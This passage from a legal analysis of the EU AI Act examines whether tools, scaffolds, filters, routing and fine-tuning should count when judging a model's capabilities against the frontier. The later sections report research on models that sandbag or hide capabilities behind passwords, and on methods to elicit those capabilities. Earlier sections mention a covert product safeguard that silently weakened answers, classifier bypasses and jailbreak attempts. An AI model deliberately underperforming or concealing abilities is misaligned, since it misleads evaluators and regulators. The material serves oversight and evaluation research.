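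Recital 97 gives a user interface as its example of the further components that turn a model into a system. A plain text window is therefore a further component, as is a terminal. A supporter of the narrow reading could still propose allowing the text window and excluding everything more elaborate, but the Act gives no reason for that distinction.

Recital 111 also states, as the European Commission reproduces it, that the "full range of capabilities in a model" could be better understood after release or "when deployers interact with the model". The Act defines a deployer as a person or organisation that uses an AI *system*, so deployers normally interact with a model through a system. The recital nonetheless describes the capabilities they find as being "in a model". It also implies that a model can have capabilities before anyone has noticed them, which is the idea behind elicitation.

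This sentence may mean only that early testing is unreliable. Its wording is tentative, since capabilities "could" be better understood later, and it comes just before the explanation of why the law uses computation as an approximation.

The purpose of the rules also favours the broad reading. According to recital 111, thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and the associated systemic risk. If thousands of businesses will connect a model to terminals, databases and email accounts, testing it without any tools predicts fairly little about the consequences.

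Excluding tools could also leave a gap between the Act's rules for models and its rules for systems. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that this distinction creates a "regulatory blind spot", because the law recognises systemic risk in models, but a system where that risk materialises may escape meaningful oversight unless it falls into a predefined high-risk category. Agents, meaning systems that can plan and act over many steps with little supervision, are an obvious example. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) conclude in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk, because that classification depends partly on intended use. Suppose a model matches the frontier only with a scaffold, and the scaffolded agent has no high-risk use. If the scaffold doesn't count, the model's provider avoids the extra duties for systemic-risk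 models, and the agent's provider avoids the main duties for high-risk systems.

A gap in a law doesn't entitle a regulator to fill it by interpretation. Sun and colleagues recommend that legislators who find a technical term too narrow widen the law's scope openly, with a special provision, instead of changing the term's meaning. This is a fair objection to calling an agent a "model", but a weaker one to giving a model a terminal during a test, because the tester can still say that the model is only the weights and architecture.

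The Act's wording alone better supports the broad reading, which allows a tester to connect a model to tools. That reading is much less helpful for deciding how many tools to connect, or whose tools to use.

### Recorded by whom, and under which conditions?

The word "recorded" in Article 3(64) ties the frontier to results that somebody has already obtained, but it doesn't settle whether tools and scaffolding count. The definition doesn't identify who does the recording, and recital 111 repeats the phrase without explaining it.

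Developers publish scores when they release models, independent testers publish their own, and public leaderboards collect both. A regulator could also combine these scores. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) derives a general measure of capability from a set of existing benchmarks, though it is the work of outside experts and not a Commission position. All of these scores depend on choices about prompts, tools and scaffolds, which a regulator would inherit by using them.

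Claude Opus 4.5 has two recorded scores on SWE-bench Pro: 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. A candidate model that scores 50% with the standard scaffold would beat the first score but not the second.

A provider seeking to avoid classification would choose 55.4% as the threshold. It could argue that "the most advanced" models should be represented by their best results. But if the reference model was tested with a strong scaffold, the candidate needs one too, because two scores match only if they measure the same thing. Published results sometimes won't allow an equal test, for example when a frontier developer used a private scaffold that it won't share. The tester would then have to rerun the reference model with software that works for both models and ignore the higher published score.

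A very literal reading would produce a different mismatch. Article 3(64) refers to capabilities *recorded* in the frontier models, but under Article 51 the candidate only has to *have* high-impact capabilities. A lawyer could conclude that the threshold depends on what testers have observed so far, while the candidate is judged by everything it can do. That would compare a well-elicited candidate with whatever scores were available for the frontier models. In the worked example with scores of 78 and 70, this would rank the weaker model higher.

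The rest of Article 51 makes this reading hard to defend. In the European Commission's consolidated text, the capabilities in point (a) are "evaluated on the basis of appropriate technical tools and methodologies". The candidate's capabilities must therefore be evaluated too, and a method that tests two models under very different conditions is hardly appropriate for deciding whether one matches the other.

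The word "recorded" is also a problem for the narrow reading. Most useful results on software repair or attacks on computer networks come from models with some kind of scaffold, because the tasks involve running commands and responding to what happens. A regulator who ignored these results would have almost no record for some of the abilities that matter most to systemic risk. A regulator who accepted them for the frontier models but tested the candidate without a scaffold would set a standard that the candidate could not fairly be expected to meet. The sensible course is to compare the candidate with the frontier models under the conditions that produced the recorded results.

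The threshold can still move. A better scaffold for an existing frontier model raises that model's recorded capabilities without changing its weights. A candidate that matched the frontier model in March could fall behind in June, then catch up once it is tested with the new scaffold.

### What Annex XIII adds

Annex XIII contains the criteria that the Commission must take into account when it designates a model, and it is the only part of the classification rules, apart from recital 111, that mentions the tools a model can use. (The "technical tools" in Article 51 are the tester's.)

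Under point (e) of the annex in the EU AI Act, the Commission must consider "the benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities of the model". The point then lists "the number of tasks without additional training", presumably tasks the model can perform, and the model's "adaptability to learn new, distinct tasks". The list ends with the model's "level of autonomy and scalability" and "the tools it has access to".

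A broad reading of the Act relies mainly on where the last phrase, about tools, appears. The drafters gave separate points to the number of parameters, the training data and the number of users, but they put tools inside the point about evaluating capabilities. They also treated autonomy as a property of the model, although Article 3(1) uses it to describe systems. A tester can learn little about a model's autonomy from single answers in a text window, and needs software that lets the model take one step after another to measure it.

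The same words can be read narrowly, since something a model "has access to" is separate from the model. On this reading, the Commission should look at a benchmark score obtained without tools and then note, as an additional consideration, that the model also comes with a search engine. The Commission seems to separate the two in its questions and answers, which list "evaluations of capabilities of the model" and "access to tools" as different criteria. The present tense may also matter, because the tools a model "has access to" are more naturally those it has now than those another company could add next year.

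The word "tools" also covers less than "scaffolding". A search engine is a tool, but a rule that makes the model check its work, or try again after an error, is not. A regulator who wanted to count the effect of such rules would have to rely on the reference to autonomy.

Annex XIII applies only when the Commission designates a model under point (b) of Article 51, because its opening words limit it to decisions that a model has capabilities or an impact "equivalent to" those in point (a). Point (a) contains no list of criteria.

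The legislators mentioned a model's tools for designation but not in point (a), so perhaps they meant tools to count only in designation. On the other hand, the Commission can't sensibly find that a model's capabilities with tools are equivalent to the capabilities in point (a) if the latter exclude tools. Carey treats the annex as offering some guidance on the "indicators and benchmarks" in point (a) too, which fits the view that tools count there as well. But the argument from equivalence isn't conclusive, because recital 111 instead refers to capabilities equivalent to those "captured by the set threshold", which is a threshold of computation, and computation has no test conditions.

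Whether tools count under point (a) matters less to the Commission than to providers. If a provider above the compute threshold persuades the Commission that its model, tested without tools, does not match the frontier, Article 51 does not prevent the Commission from then designating the same model under point (b), where it has to consider tools. A provider below the threshold is in a more difficult position, because it has to judge for itself whether its model meets point (a) without knowing whether to count results the model achieved with access to a terminal.

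### One model in three products

The distinction between models and systems is easier to assess with specific products. Suppose a developer offers one model as a plain chatbot and also sells it with built-in search and code execution, and another company builds an agent on it.

A plain chatbot is legally a system because it has an interface. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) argues that merely uploading a model to certain repositories could turn it into a system. Because so little is needed to turn a model into a system, a rule against counting anything a system does would exclude almost every test result. A chatbot's interface only carries text in and out, so a tester can attribute the answers to the model.

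Sun and colleagues place the chatbot's system prompt outside the model. But a prompt that tells the model to reason before answering adds no knowledge of the subject, and the model still has to work out the answers. If the prompt instead contained worked solutions to problems much like those in the test, some of the credit would belong to whoever wrote the solutions.

With built-in search, the model can answer questions about events after its training ended. The search index supplies the facts, while the model chooses what to search for, which pages to rely on and how to combine them. Similarly, with code execution, the model can multiply two 40-digit numbers by writing a one-line program, and the computer does the arithmetic. It is reasonable to credit the model with finding the answers when it has these tools, but not with supplying the facts or doing the arithmetic itself.

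A tester doesn't have to separate these contributions completely to find parity, because parity depends on a comparison. If the reference model gets the same search index and the same means of running code, neither model has the advantage of better tools. The remaining difference comes from the models and from how well each works with those tools. But if each model uses its own developer's search engine, one may score higher because its index is better.

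The law is fairly clear about the developer's responsibility for the bundled product. Under recital 97, a company that puts its own model into its own system and makes the system available is treated as having put the model on the market too. Sun and colleagues add that packaging a model with filters or other components doesn't change what the model is or the company's duties as its provider.

Companies' labels don't reliably show what they tested. Sun and colleagues point out that OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 but has used "System Card" since GPT-4, and that Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7. Google's "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro, however, describes safety filtering in the product. A regulator who takes a frontier score from one of these documents has to find out whether the company tested the model alone or with its tools.

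The developer might argue that tools count for the bundled product but not for the plain chatbot. Recital 111 gives this some support, since it allows thresholds and benchmarks to take into account how a model will reach the market. But Article 51 classifies the model, and both products contain the same one. It would be strange for the same weights to have high-impact capabilities in one product but not the other. If the model can do something in the bundled product, that still counts as evidence of its capabilities even if the developer also sells it without tools.

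The hardest case is an agent that another company builds on the developer's model. Gardhouse and colleagues quote the Commission's guidance that an agent will contain at least one general-purpose model and will count as a system, because it usually has an interface. They also note that model providers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when a model is used in a particular agent with particular tools. If the agent's results count towards the model's classification, the developer's legal position depends partly on how the other company built the agent.

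The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities does not depend on who discovers them. According to Recital 111, some are expected to emerge when deployers use the model. An agent's score is stronger evidence about a model when more of the agent's success comes from that model. The agent may be a simple loop that passes commands to a terminal and returns the results, or it may include a private database, detailed procedures written by specialists and a second model that does the planning. If that second model comes from a frontier developer, the agent's score is poor evidence about the first model.

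A tester can estimate how much the model contributes to an agent's score by swapping parts. Say the agent completes 72 of 100 tasks with the developer's model inside it. If it completes only 25 with a much weaker model, the original model accounted for much of the success. If it still completes 68, nearly all of the success comes from the rest of the agent, and the score of 72 is little evidence of whether the original model matches the frontier. The tester can also move the original model to an ordinary scaffold. If it scores 65 there, most of the ability doesn't depend on the other company's software. These swaps can expose a misleading result, but they don't give an exact percentage for the model's share, since some models and scaffolds work unusually well together.

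Responsibility for an output is a separate question from what the model can do. Sun and colleagues discuss a Chinese criminal case that illustrates this. In September 2025, a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of an app called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court faulted them rather than the underlying model because components they had added to the system elicited the material. But the model must have been able to produce the material for those components to elicit it. A court may have good reason to hold the builder of an agent responsible for what the agent does, while a regulator uses the same behaviour as evidence of what the model can do.

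Sun and colleagues support a proposal that providers state in their documentation exactly where they think their model ends. This would make test results easier to interpret, but it would also let providers draw the line where it benefits them most. A regulator should therefore start its inquiry with the statement but not treat it as conclusive.

A reasonable rule for all of these products would count what a model achieves with general-purpose tools that the reference model can also use, and exclude results that depend on specialist knowledge or another model's work inside the agent. This rule is compatible with the Act's text, but no provision requires it.

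### Would the proposed definitions of "frontier AI" and "AI agent" help?

The Act does not define "frontier AI" or "AI agent", but a newer proposal would define both. According to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), the proposal dates from 3 June 2026, and the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must agree on it before it can become law.

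The European Commission's proposal defines frontier AI to include both models and the systems that companies build on them. Either must be able to do many kinds of task and must "approach, reach or exceed" the best that now exists. An AI agent is an AI system, or a coordinated set of them, that can perceive its environment and act on it with some autonomy, "using tools as needed to achieve specific goals".

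These definitions show that the Commission can mention models and systems together when it wants to cover both, whereas Article 3(64) of the AI Act mentions only models. This is weak evidence for a narrow reading of the Act, because the Commission proposed the definitions in 2026 and the Parliament and the Council adopted the Act in 2024. The definition of an agent supports the narrow reading a little more, since it makes the agent a system and treats tools as something the system uses. That agrees with the Commission's existing guidance but leaves open whether a tester may use an agent to find out what the model inside it can do.

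The definitions would also apply only "for the purposes of this Regulation", and the proposal's purpose, promoting European AI, is very different from the AI Act's. A frontier project that involves at least three member states and meets certain other criteria could receive computing time from the Union and national governments. *CADA*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection non-profit, calls the definition of frontier AI loose and finds virtually no obligations for companies in the parts of the proposal that promote AI and data centres.

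A loose definition does little harm when it is used to decide who may apply for support, but it would be a poor test for imposing legal duties. A model can "approach" the state of the art without matching it, and the proposal doesn't specify how to measure the gap. A European developer could therefore tell the Commission, without contradicting itself, that its agent is frontier AI and deserves computing time, and that the model inside it does not match the most advanced models under the AI Act.

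The proposal may be more useful for its support of research on testing. It would fund methods for testing advanced agents throughout their life cycle, as well as the software that coordinates several agents. These methods could help a regulator separate a model's contribution from that of the surrounding software, even if the new definitions never applied to the AI Act.

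## Do refusals, filters and routing in the deployed product count?

Tools and scaffolding can raise a model's score above what it achieves in a plain text window. A provider may also add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, or routing requests to a weaker model. A tester who uses the released product will then record lower scores in the areas those safeguards cover, and a provider near the frontier may want the Commission to rely on those scores.

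### The case for judging the product

The Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable models because those models might harm public health, safety and society, and the public uses a model only through a product. A model's ability to help design a pathogen harms nobody as long as nobody outside the company can get it to help. Judging the product would also reward good safeguards, since a company that spent heavily on filters could avoid duties that applied to a careless rival.

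Testing the deployed product would let anyone with an account check the results. It would also have prevented the confusion over Llama 4, when Meta's leaderboard score came from a version it had not released. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, argues that evaluators should now report both a model's peak score and what developers can count on in practice.

### From the weights to the user

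When a user asks a chatbot to turn a known software flaw into a working attack, the model receives the request together with a system prompt, and the prompt alone can change the response. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had become worse in some respects, and that changes to the chat product's system prompt largely dealt with the problem. A tester who connected directly to the model, without that prompt, could still see the worse responses.

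An input filter may read the request before the model answers, while an output filter checks the answer. Input filters are often classifiers, separate AI systems that sort text into acceptable and suspect. If the classifier flags the request, the tester learns only about the classifier, not the model.

If the request gets through, the model may still refuse because its developer trained it to. Refusal training changes the weights, so its effects are present wherever the weights are used. The tester sees a refusal written by the model or, sometimes, a weak answer that is hard to distinguish from a lack of ability.

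Routing replaces the refusal with an answer from another model. Users generally prefer this, but it makes testing harder because the transcript contains a competent answer from a model that isn't being tested. Providers also search past conversations for patterns of misuse, and a short test would never reveal this safeguard.

### Claude Fable 5 and the weaker model behind it

In June 2026, Anthropic released two products built on the same weights. Claude Fable 5 was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted and went to a small group of organisations that defend important software. Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and the product notified the user.

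Anthropic set these filters cautiously. Most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8, including harmless ones. The company reported that the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that in the other sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. Its own test scores, in per cent, show how much depends on the subject:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
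|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 95.5 | 95 | 88.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software repair) | 80.3 | 80 | 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 |
| ProgramBench (rebuilding a compiled program) | 84–93 | Not reported | 79–88 |

The safeguards made little difference on software repair. On Terminal-Bench, they triggered in 20.9% of trials, which Opus 4.8 then finished. If Fable 5 had matched Opus 4.8 on those trials and Mythos 5 on the rest, it would have scored about 86.9%. It actually scored 84.3%, perhaps because the flagged tasks were harder than average or because switching models partway through a task hurt performance. Either way, the score combines the work of two models. Anthropic gave no separate ProgramBench result for Fable 5 because the cybersecurity filters block the test's central task.

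The difference is largest in hacking. Anthropic found Mythos 5 far ahead of Opus 4.8 at skills such as developing exploits, while Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because Opus 4.8 was answering in its place. The default product's result also depends on how the tester connects. The chat apps reroute a flagged request automatically, but the standard programming interface blocks it by default and returns a reason. When Anthropic ran hacking tests with Fable 5 set to block flagged requests, the model made no progress.

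Independent testers had to decide how to score the rerouted answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded rerouting in about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, kept the blended answers, and ranked Fable 5 first. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) also reports results with Opus 4.8 as a substitute. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Vals AI also published a second set of results, in which it counted every refusal as a failure. Fable 5's score on the overall Vals AI index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th. Anthropic reports 94.1% on the same benchmark for Mythos 5, which has identical weights.

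Although the 55.56% score doesn't show that the model lost its knowledge of chemistry, a regulator who used it to assess the model as a candidate would find that the model seemed far from the frontier in science. If the regulator used it as the reference score, 93 other models would be at or above the frontier on that test. Judging models as deployed products could therefore exclude one of the most capable models from the class and include dozens of weaker ones.

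Leaving out the flagged questions only partly solves the problem. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of them. It passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed itself, close to GPT-5.5's 23.8% and well above Opus 4.8's 15.8%. But the missing tasks are not a random sample, because the filters removed those flagged as related to cybersecurity or biology, where a regulator most needs a result.

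One of Fable 5's original safeguards weakened the product's answers, without telling users, when they asked for help building frontier AI models. An affected benchmark run would have produced a low score with no sign of the cause. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, on the blog thezvi, quotes Anthropic's original description, which mentions altered prompts and steering vectors (adjustments to a model's internal activity while it runs). *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and that it apologised after criticism and made the safeguard visible.

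The product also changed faster than a regulator could classify it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the US government imposed export controls on 12 June, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic suspended everyone's access for almost three weeks. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic described no change to the underlying model.

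Refusals were still frequent when a successor, Fable 5.1, came out in September, although Anthropic had loosened the filters to allow some searches for software vulnerabilities. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the model scored 85.02% on Terminal-Bench with help from two other Claude models, and 79.03% when the tasks they helped with count as failures.

### Models that anyone can download

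When a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can run the model on their own computers. They run it without the developer's classifiers, routing and system prompt unless somebody rebuilds them. The effects of refusal training are included in the weights, but further training can remove them.

This makes it hard to say what the default product is. A developer might run a filtered chat site and publish the same model's weights on the same day. A test of the site would show what its visitors get, but little about what someone could do with the weights and a few rented computers. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", and its recitals list direct download as one of those ways.

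If two companies had equally capable models and only one published its weights, a product standard could place the published model at the frontier and the other below it. I object to that result because Article 3(64) refers to a model's ability, while the standard measures how accessible that ability is. A defender of the standard might still accept the result because the published model is easier to misuse.

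Others may also obtain a closed model's capabilities without its safeguards. Anthropic judged that a highly sophisticated state attacker making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unfiltered biological capabilities, for instance by stealing the weights. It did not think such attackers were currently prioritizing this. Distillation is a slower route, in which a competitor could train its own model on the original's answers and release it without the same safeguards.

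### What the Commission says about mitigations

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) address safeguards when describing how a provider can contest a classification. The provider may argue either that its model lacks high-impact capabilities or that the model has them but presents no systemic risk.

Under paragraph 40, a provider cannot base the second argument on safeguards, because mitigations "already or planned to be implemented" are not "suitable grounds" for excluding a model. The Commission reasons that such a model "still poses systemic risks", which the provider must keep assessing and reducing. Safeguards can count towards that duty.

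The European Commission still allows a provider to argue that its model doesn't present systemic risks "for other reasons", and Article 52 refers to a model's "specific characteristics". Neither the guidelines nor the FAQ gives an example of a reason that would succeed.

Paragraph 40 may also leave a loophole, because it concerns models that have high-impact capabilities. A provider could deny that its model has them and submit the deployed product's benchmark results, with every refusal marked wrong, as evidence that the model is behind the frontier. The guidelines ask for actual or forecast benchmark results without specifying whether filters should be on. They also strongly advise providers to supply other information that bears on capability, such as the model's architecture, training techniques and expected tool use, but do not include safeguards among the examples. If the Commission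 accepted the filtered scores, a provider could win its case with the same safeguards that paragraph 40 disregards. The Commission would probably reject such scores, but it would be better if the guidelines said so.

The notification timetable is another reason to doubt that scores measured with filters on should count. Providers plan their computation in advance, so the European Commission expects them to estimate it before the main training run and, if the estimate meets the threshold, to notify the Commission soon after making it. There is no product to test at that stage, and although a provider can forecast the model's capabilities from earlier models, its filters may not exist yet.

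Counting filtered scores would also cause problems after a successful challenge. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially. If those facts included a classifier's behaviour, each adjustment might require a new notification. Anthropic, for example, replaced one of Fable 5's classifiers within a month of launch. A provider could also win its challenge with broad filters and loosen them later.

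### Would near-perfect guardrails make a difference?

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue on legal grounds that safeguards should be given more weight. They accept that Article 51 seems at first to make high-impact capabilities sufficient for classification, but find the result inconsistent with the purpose and structure of the rules. On that reading, any of the most advanced models would count as systemically risky, even one that could not cause such a risk because of "near-perfect guardrails".

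They therefore read Article 51 together with the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). On this reading, a model must both have high-impact capabilities and present a risk that meets that definition.

Article 52 supports this reading. It lets a provider argue that a model above the threshold exceptionally presents no systemic risk, and that argument would have little purpose if capability alone decided the classification. The Commission also accepts that a highly capable model may present no systemic risk. Unlike Hacker and colleagues, though, it won't accept safeguards as the reason, and it can point to Article 51, which classifies a model as soon as it meets either of the listed conditions.

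Article 3(65) requires the risk to be "specific" to high-impact capabilities, which a provider with strong filters could use in its favor. Hacker and colleagues conclude, somewhat reluctantly, that a risk is specific to the most advanced models when its probability and severity together are significantly higher than in less advanced ones. Filters can reduce the probability. If Fable 5's users can get help with hacking only from Opus 4.8, then releasing Fable 5 adds little to the hacking risk that Opus 4.8 already posed. Anthropic maintains that Fable 5 provides no unique offensive capabilities, and it found that several weaker models could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report.

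These safeguards are strong but not near-perfect. Participants in a paid programme spent over 1,000 hours attacking them without finding a universal jailbreak, a prompt that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour. However, UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test, and Anthropic thinks universal jailbreaks probably can't be ruled out completely. Filters on users' requests also offer no protection if the weights are stolen, and only limited protection against a model that takes harmful actions while doing a permitted task.

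Exempting a model because of its filters would be circular, even if the filters were perfect. A provider whose filters took its model out of the class would no longer have the Act's extra duties, including those to test the model and secure its weights. But the exemption would be justified only while the filters worked and the weights stayed secure. Hacker and colleagues mention guardrails briefly, as an example, and don't explain how a regulator would verify or preserve them. Their main criticism of the Act's definition is that it ignores serious risks from less advanced models, and they don't argue for lighter regulation.

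### Having a capability and causing a risk

A model can have a dangerous ability that currently causes little risk because only a few trusted people can use it. Mythos 5's hacking skills are close to an example. A model far from the frontier can also cause serious harm. Hacker and colleagues give the example of ordinary image models that people use to make fake nude pictures. Evidence about a model's abilities can therefore be poor evidence about its risk, and vice versa.

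A model has a capability if it can do the task when nothing blocks the attempt. A refusal reveals almost nothing about that, and a rerouted answer shows what a different model can do. The risk from a capability depends on who can reach it, how much effort they need and what harm they could do. The deployed product therefore matters a great deal when assessing risk, including its filters, the security of the model's weights and the number of users.

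A parity finding under Article 51(1)(a) concerns the model's capabilities, because those are what Article 3(64) compares. A tester should switch off filters and routing for both the candidate and the reference model, as CAISI did with the American models it compared with GLM-5.2. Results from the deployed product are better suited to checking whether a provider has reduced its risks, or to a designation based on a model's impact.

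In its own testing, Anthropic used Mythos 5 to measure the model's underlying capabilities and Fable 5 to measure what users would experience. For expert tests related to biological and chemical weapons, it used an earlier helpful-only variant, without the training that makes the released model refuse. This variant still showed some tendency to refuse or underperform on a small fraction of the tasks, but Anthropic thought the effect was too small to change its conclusions. Anthropic expected the variant and the final Mythos 5 to have broadly similar dangerous capabilities, but did not compare them directly.

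## Does fine-tuning reveal a capability or create a new one?

After switching off a product's filters and routing, a tester still has to deal with the model's refusal training, and removing that means changing the weights. A provider may object that a model with new weights is a new model, and that its score is weak evidence about the one on the market.

### Why testers fine-tune

A model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one. To find out, developers can test a helpful-only variant, as Anthropic did in its weapons-related tests. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, calls this approach convenient because developers can use the same variant to test many capabilities. The main alternative is to fine-tune the model for the specific task being tested.

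Fine-tuning can also teach a model an answer format. A grading program that looks for a single letter will fail a model that explains its choice in a paragraph, even if the choice is right. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that models learn a format quickly and a skill more slowly. They recommend scoring only the answer itself, so that better formatting isn't mistaken for greater ability.

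The most disputed use of fine-tuning is to recover a skill that the model has but doesn't show. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) mentions a study in which some models gave worse answers to users who said they were uneducated. It also discusses the possibility that a developer could deliberately hide a model's abilities from auditors, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions.

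The objection to counting fine-tuned scores is that enough training can teach a model almost anything. A model trained on the test's own answers can score 100%, which nobody would call elicitation. A model trained on 50,000 similar problems with solutions may score nearly as well without having seen any of the test questions. That score is accurate for the trained model, but if it counted as the original model's score, many models well behind the frontier could match the frontier on any test for which somebody had enough training data.

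Greenblatt and colleagues face the same problem with prompts. They count a model as having a capability if some "reasonable" prompt brings it out, meaning one that doesn't supply the capability. It is reasonable to ask a model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but not to paste a French–English dictionary into the prompt. A similar rule for fine-tuning would allow training that tells a model which of its skills to use and exclude training that supplies the skill, but unfortunately one set of examples can do both.

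### What the original model could already produce

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) bases the distinction on what the original model could produce within a realistic budget. Training that makes those answers more frequent is elicitation, and training that lets the model produce new answers within such a budget is creation.

Their argument uses a formula for training that rewards good answers but penalises the model for moving far from its original behaviour:

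q(y) = p(y) × exp(R(y) / β) / Z

Here p(y) is the probability that the original model gives answer y to a question, q(y) is the probability after training, and R(y) is the reward for that answer. β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong answer gets 0, and β is 0.2. Training then multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^5, or about 148. A model that was right 1% of the time will be right about 60% of the time. But a model that was right one time in a billion will still be right only about one time in 7 million.

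The model that was right 1% of the time already had the skill within reach, since a tester who sampled 100 answers would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one right answer. Sampling the unmodified model many times is therefore a useful check on a fine-tuned result, but it doesn't give a fixed boundary between revealing a skill and creating one. A skill that appears once in 10,000 attempts is within reach for a tester who can make 100,000, but not for one who can make only 100. Li and Liu accept that the boundary depends on the tester's budget. They also warn that the type of training doesn't determine whether a skill was revealed or created, because worked examples from a stronger model can pass on behaviour that the weaker one would not have produced alone.

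### Models with a deliberately hidden skill

Nobody knows how much skill remains hidden in an ordinary model, so Greenblatt and colleagues built models with a known amount of hidden skill. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then fine-tuned these models without the password and compared the results with the scores the models had reached with it.

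Training on a single good worked answer often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing programs or solving mathematics problems. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter carries much less information than a full solution. Training on one subject usually recovered performance in others too, even when each subject had its own password. This is good evidence of elicitation, because examples from one subject can hardly supply the answers in another.

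Fine-tuning on worked answers from a weak model often left the score well below its known ceiling, however many answers the experimenters used. When they had no worked answers and could only reward correct attempts, training often succeeded, but it did worse on mathematics because the locked model rarely found a correct solution to reward. Li and Liu's formula predicts this, since a reward has little effect on an answer that hardly ever occurs.

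These locks may also have been unusually easy to undo, because the experimenters added most of them by fine-tuning. In a small artificial task, models trained from the start to hide the skill needed two to four times as much data to unlock.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared several elicitation methods, and *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) summarises the results. Prompting recovered hidden skills in some cases, but only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs, failed.

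Le and colleagues then found a form of steering that works. They recorded a model's internal activity when it answered honestly and when it withheld answers, then set a few measurements of that activity to their values from the honest answers. On eleven password-locked models, this recovered 94 to 101% of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning, without changing any weights. The adjustment is the same for every question, so it can't contain the answers, which must come from the model. The recovered performance is therefore clearer evidence of a hidden skill than a higher score after fine-tuning.

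The method recovered only 44% of the gap on one of the models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. It failed on models with a further protection called circuit-breaking, which disrupts their internal activity when the password is missing. It also needs a sample of honest behaviour, which for the password-locked models came from using the password. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) points out that a tester who knows the password does not need elicitation. In its experiments, the testers instead wrote the opening of the model's answer, which partly recovered the hidden skill without any training.

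### When one example does too much

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) came closer to the conditions of a real evaluation. At the UK AI Security Institute, one team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and another team had to work out which ones. Prompting was unreliable, and after 160 hours of work without fine-tuning, the second team had classified only one of the five models correctly.

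Training on a single correct example recovered skills much more effectively. It raised every underperforming model to at least its full hidden performance on the task in question. But it also raised the scores of some models that were not underperforming, so the second team still classified only two of the five correctly.

A model called Oak scored 13 percentage points higher on a set of hacking exercises when given the password that unlocked its hidden skill. Fine-tuning it on one example instead raised its score by about 35 points. The experiment can't show whether the other 22 or so points came from ordinary under-elicitation, for instance if the example showed Oak a better way to use its tools, or from something new that the example taught it.

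Tic-tac-toe was the clearest case of teaching. One example brought most models close to 100%, because it contained a winning game and their opponent always played the same moves. A model could win every time by copying that game. Needing only one example therefore doesn't prove that a model already had the skill.

Removing refusals didn't reveal the hidden skills either. When the second team trained the models to answer harmful requests, refusals fell almost to zero, but scores on most other tests also fell. A helpful-only variant deals with open refusals, but a tester can't assume that it will also stop a model from quietly giving poor answers. Hidden skills may be even harder to reveal in newer test models. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes one that resists prompting and some kinds of further training much better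 than earlier models.

### Measuring how much the training supplied

Donoway and colleagues propose measuring how much useful information a model absorbs during fine-tuning. Their measure, excess description length, is

EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L)

where ℓᵢ is the cost in bits of the i-th training answer just before the model trains on it, and L is the average cost of a new answer once training is over. An answer costs more bits when the model gives it a lower probability. A pure guess among four options costs 2 bits.

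Suppose two models start by guessing, at 2 bits per answer, and both end up at 0.3. One gets there after 10 examples, so it has absorbed 10 × 1.7 = 17 bits. The other improves steadily over 1,000 examples, averaging 0.85 bits above its final level, so it has absorbed 850 bits. Both models have the same scores before and after training, but the first probably had the skill already, while the second probably had to learn it.

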